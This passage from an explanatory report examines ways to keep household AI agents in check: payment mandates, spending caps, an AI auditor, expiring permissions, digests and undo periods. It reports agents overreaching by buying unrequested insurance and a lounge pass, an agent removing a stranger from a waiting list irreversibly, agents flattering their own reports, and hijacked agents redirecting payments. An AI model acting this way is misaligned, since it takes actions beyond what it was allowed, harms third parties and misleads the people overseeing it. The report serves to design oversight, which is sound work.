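Rules that software can enforce are most developed for payments. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user gives permission to pay through a mandate, a signed digital record of what the agent may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* says that a user who is present approves the finalized purchase, while a user who will be absent approves limits beforehand and the agent later buys within them. Google's example of the second case is an agent that buys tickets the moment they go on sale.

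Suppose Nora wants her agent to pay for broadband this way. The agent drafts the limits, and ordinary software that isn't an AI model must show them to her. When she approves them, that software or the agent's provider signs the mandate. Each month the agent produces a second signed record for that month's payment, and the payment companies' software compares it with her limits. This software must be fixed code, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a payment outside those limits.

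The limits listed in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include which companies the agent may pay, the most it may pay each time, a total budget, how often and how many times it may pay, and between which dates. Nora could allow up to twelve monthly payments to her broadband company, of no more than $65 each and $780 in total. When the price rose from $60 to $80 in March, the payment would fail. She would learn about the increase, which a direct debit would have hidden from her, but she might also get a late fee.

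The limit of twelve payments would also force her to renew the mandate after a year. But that limit is optional, and a provider can also leave out the expiry date, though AP2 recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish its task. AP2's *Agent Authorization* explains how users approve mandates and how companies check them, but it doesn't include a step for a user to revoke one.

Other systems are stricter. Under Mastercard's Verifiable Intent specification, permissions for unattended purchases last between 24 hours and 30 days. Agentic Commerce's *Delegate payment*, part of a rival protocol, shows a permission for a single payment with a maximum amount, a named merchant and an expiry time. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry standards body, began work in April on common standards that draw on AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

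Households may have to wait for AP2's mandates. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) had to build their own test system to examine the April version of AP2 in *Beyond the Mandate*, because no complete public one existed. Mandates also cover only buying and paying. If the agent switched the couple to a cheaper car policy with a $1,000 deductible, the premium would be within every spending limit. A mandate also would not stop the agent from cancelling their roadside assistance.

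### Spending caps and a second reviewer

In Yan's simulated day, a spending cap alone would not reliably have held the agent to the user's request. The user had asked for a $35 ride to the airport, and the agent also tried to buy $12 insurance and a $25 lounge pass. A per-purchase limit high enough for the ride would also have allowed both extras. A total budget of $35 would have covered the ride exactly, but in one of the two sequences Yan used, the insurance came first, leaving too little for the ride. Allowing payments only to the ride company would have solved the problem.

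Limiting how often an agent may depart from a plan can work better than limiting how much money it may redirect. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an alternative recipient for each, but wants at most one payment redirected. A cap on redirected money must be at least 12 to let the agent redirect the largest payment, but a cap of 12 also lets it redirect all three small ones.

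Suppose the payer wants only the largest payment redirected, and a criminal has taken over the agent. Under the cap, the criminal can send the largest payment to its old recipient and redirect the other three, so all 24 units go to the wrong place. A limit of one redirection reduces the worst-case loss to 16 units. In larger sets of payments that Zheng and colleagues analysed, the worst-case loss fell by about 3% to 17%. The mathematics is solid, but it doesn't show whether people would set such limits sensibly.

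Whenever a legitimate bill exceeds a spending cap, either the agent prompts the household or the payment fails. This will happen more often as prices rise, so caps need revisiting too.

The model-review group in Yan's experiment tested a second AI model as an auditor. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three necessary ones, and cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10. The people it alerted then approved 46% of the overreach. If the software had blocked everything the model flagged, none of the overreach would have happened, but the agent couldn't have booked the ride to the airport either. This test covered only one model and one scripted day, so it is weak evidence of how often an auditor would catch overreach at home. Anthropic's reviewer, which could block actions itself, stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in its own test.

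An auditor could also review the rules themselves. Every few months it might ask the couple whether sixty days still suits them now that they have less money, or whether they meant the rule to cover Nora's mother. This is only an idea so far, and an auditor from the same company as the agent would share that company's commercial interests.

### Permissions that run out

An expiry date makes an instruction end unless somebody renews it. Subscriptions have worked this way when payment cards were replaced, and far more people than usual stopped paying. A lapsed permission is often less of a problem than a lapsed service. If the couple's permission to switch insurers runs out, the car stays insured with the current company, but if the permission to *pay* the insurer runs out, they could end up driving uninsured.

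A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a household renews a permission every *T* months. Each renewal takes *c* dollars' worth of attention, and with probability *f* the household misses the message and loses *K* dollars because the permission lapsed. The chance that the instruction stops matching the household's wishes in a given year is *r*, and it then costs them *L* dollars a month until the next renewal, which is *T*/2 months away on average. The yearly cost is roughly

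12(*c* + *fK*)/*T* + *rLT*/2

The table uses invented values: $2 worth of attention per renewal, one missed message in ten, a one-in-four chance each year that the instruction goes out of date, and a loss of $15 a month once it does.

| Renewal every | Yearly cost if a lapse costs $10 | Yearly cost if a lapse costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Month | $38 | $626 |
| 3 months | $18 | $214 |
| 6 months | $17 | $115 |
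| 12 months | $26 | $75 |
| 24 months | $47 | $71 |

The best interval between reviews is four to five months when a lapse does little harm and about a year and a half when it costs $500. Even at that longer interval, the risk of a lapse cancels most of what the household gains from reviewing the instruction. These figures assume that one message in ten goes unanswered, which is probably optimistic. At least seven in ten households left Ofgem's letters about cheaper energy unanswered. At that rate, the best interval rises to about eight months when a lapse does little harm and four years when it costs $500.

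So a provider should let permissions to cancel, switch or share data expire after a few months, and keep essential payments going while it asks about them. The renewal message should list what the agent did under the rule, including the gym and the newspaper, so that the couple has something to react to. They might approve a bare "Continue?" by reflex, as with any other approval prompt.

Short expiry dates quickly become a nuisance. Verifiable Intent sets a maximum of 30 days, so an instruction meant to last all year needs at least a dozen fresh approvals, and a household with ten such instructions needs at least 120. Renewing them twice a year would take 20 approvals.

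Agent Auth Protocol's *AAP/1.0*, a draft specification, also proposes ending permissions after events such as the end of a task, a period of inactivity or a certain amount of use. A limit on use suits an agent that works every day. If the sixty-day rule had expired after three cancellations, it would have ended after the gym membership, before the agent reached the newspaper or the roadside assistance.

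### Digests and undo periods

A monthly digest replaces many prompts with one message. It would stay short by listing only exceptions, such as a price that rose, a new company or a rule that the agent applied for the first time. A household that ignores the digest loses no services. But households have to trust whoever decides what counts as an exception, and agents' reports tend to make their own work look better than it was. It would be safer to have ordinary software write the digest by comparing this month's bank statement with last month's. The software could also include one or two routine actions at random, so that the household sometimes sees what the agent treated as normal.

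For actions the agent can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can stop the action, or a chance to undo it afterwards. People who are happy with what the agent is doing don't need to respond to either. Yan didn't test these suggestions.

An undo button works only if the agent or the company has kept whatever is needed to reverse the action. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a booking system. When asked to undo this, it couldn't restore the person's place. The couple could easily get their newspaper back, but if they had given up a discount that is closed to new customers, they might never get it again. In such cases the agent would have to wait before acting, but a week's delay before each cancellation will sometimes let another payment through, and an offer that lasts only as long as a phone call would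 expire.

Undo periods are also useful only if someone checks before they end. If Nora opens her agent's log on one random day a month, she has about a 23% chance of seeing a cancellation within its seven-day undo period. A message on the day of the cancellation would improve her chances, but she would have one more notification to read.
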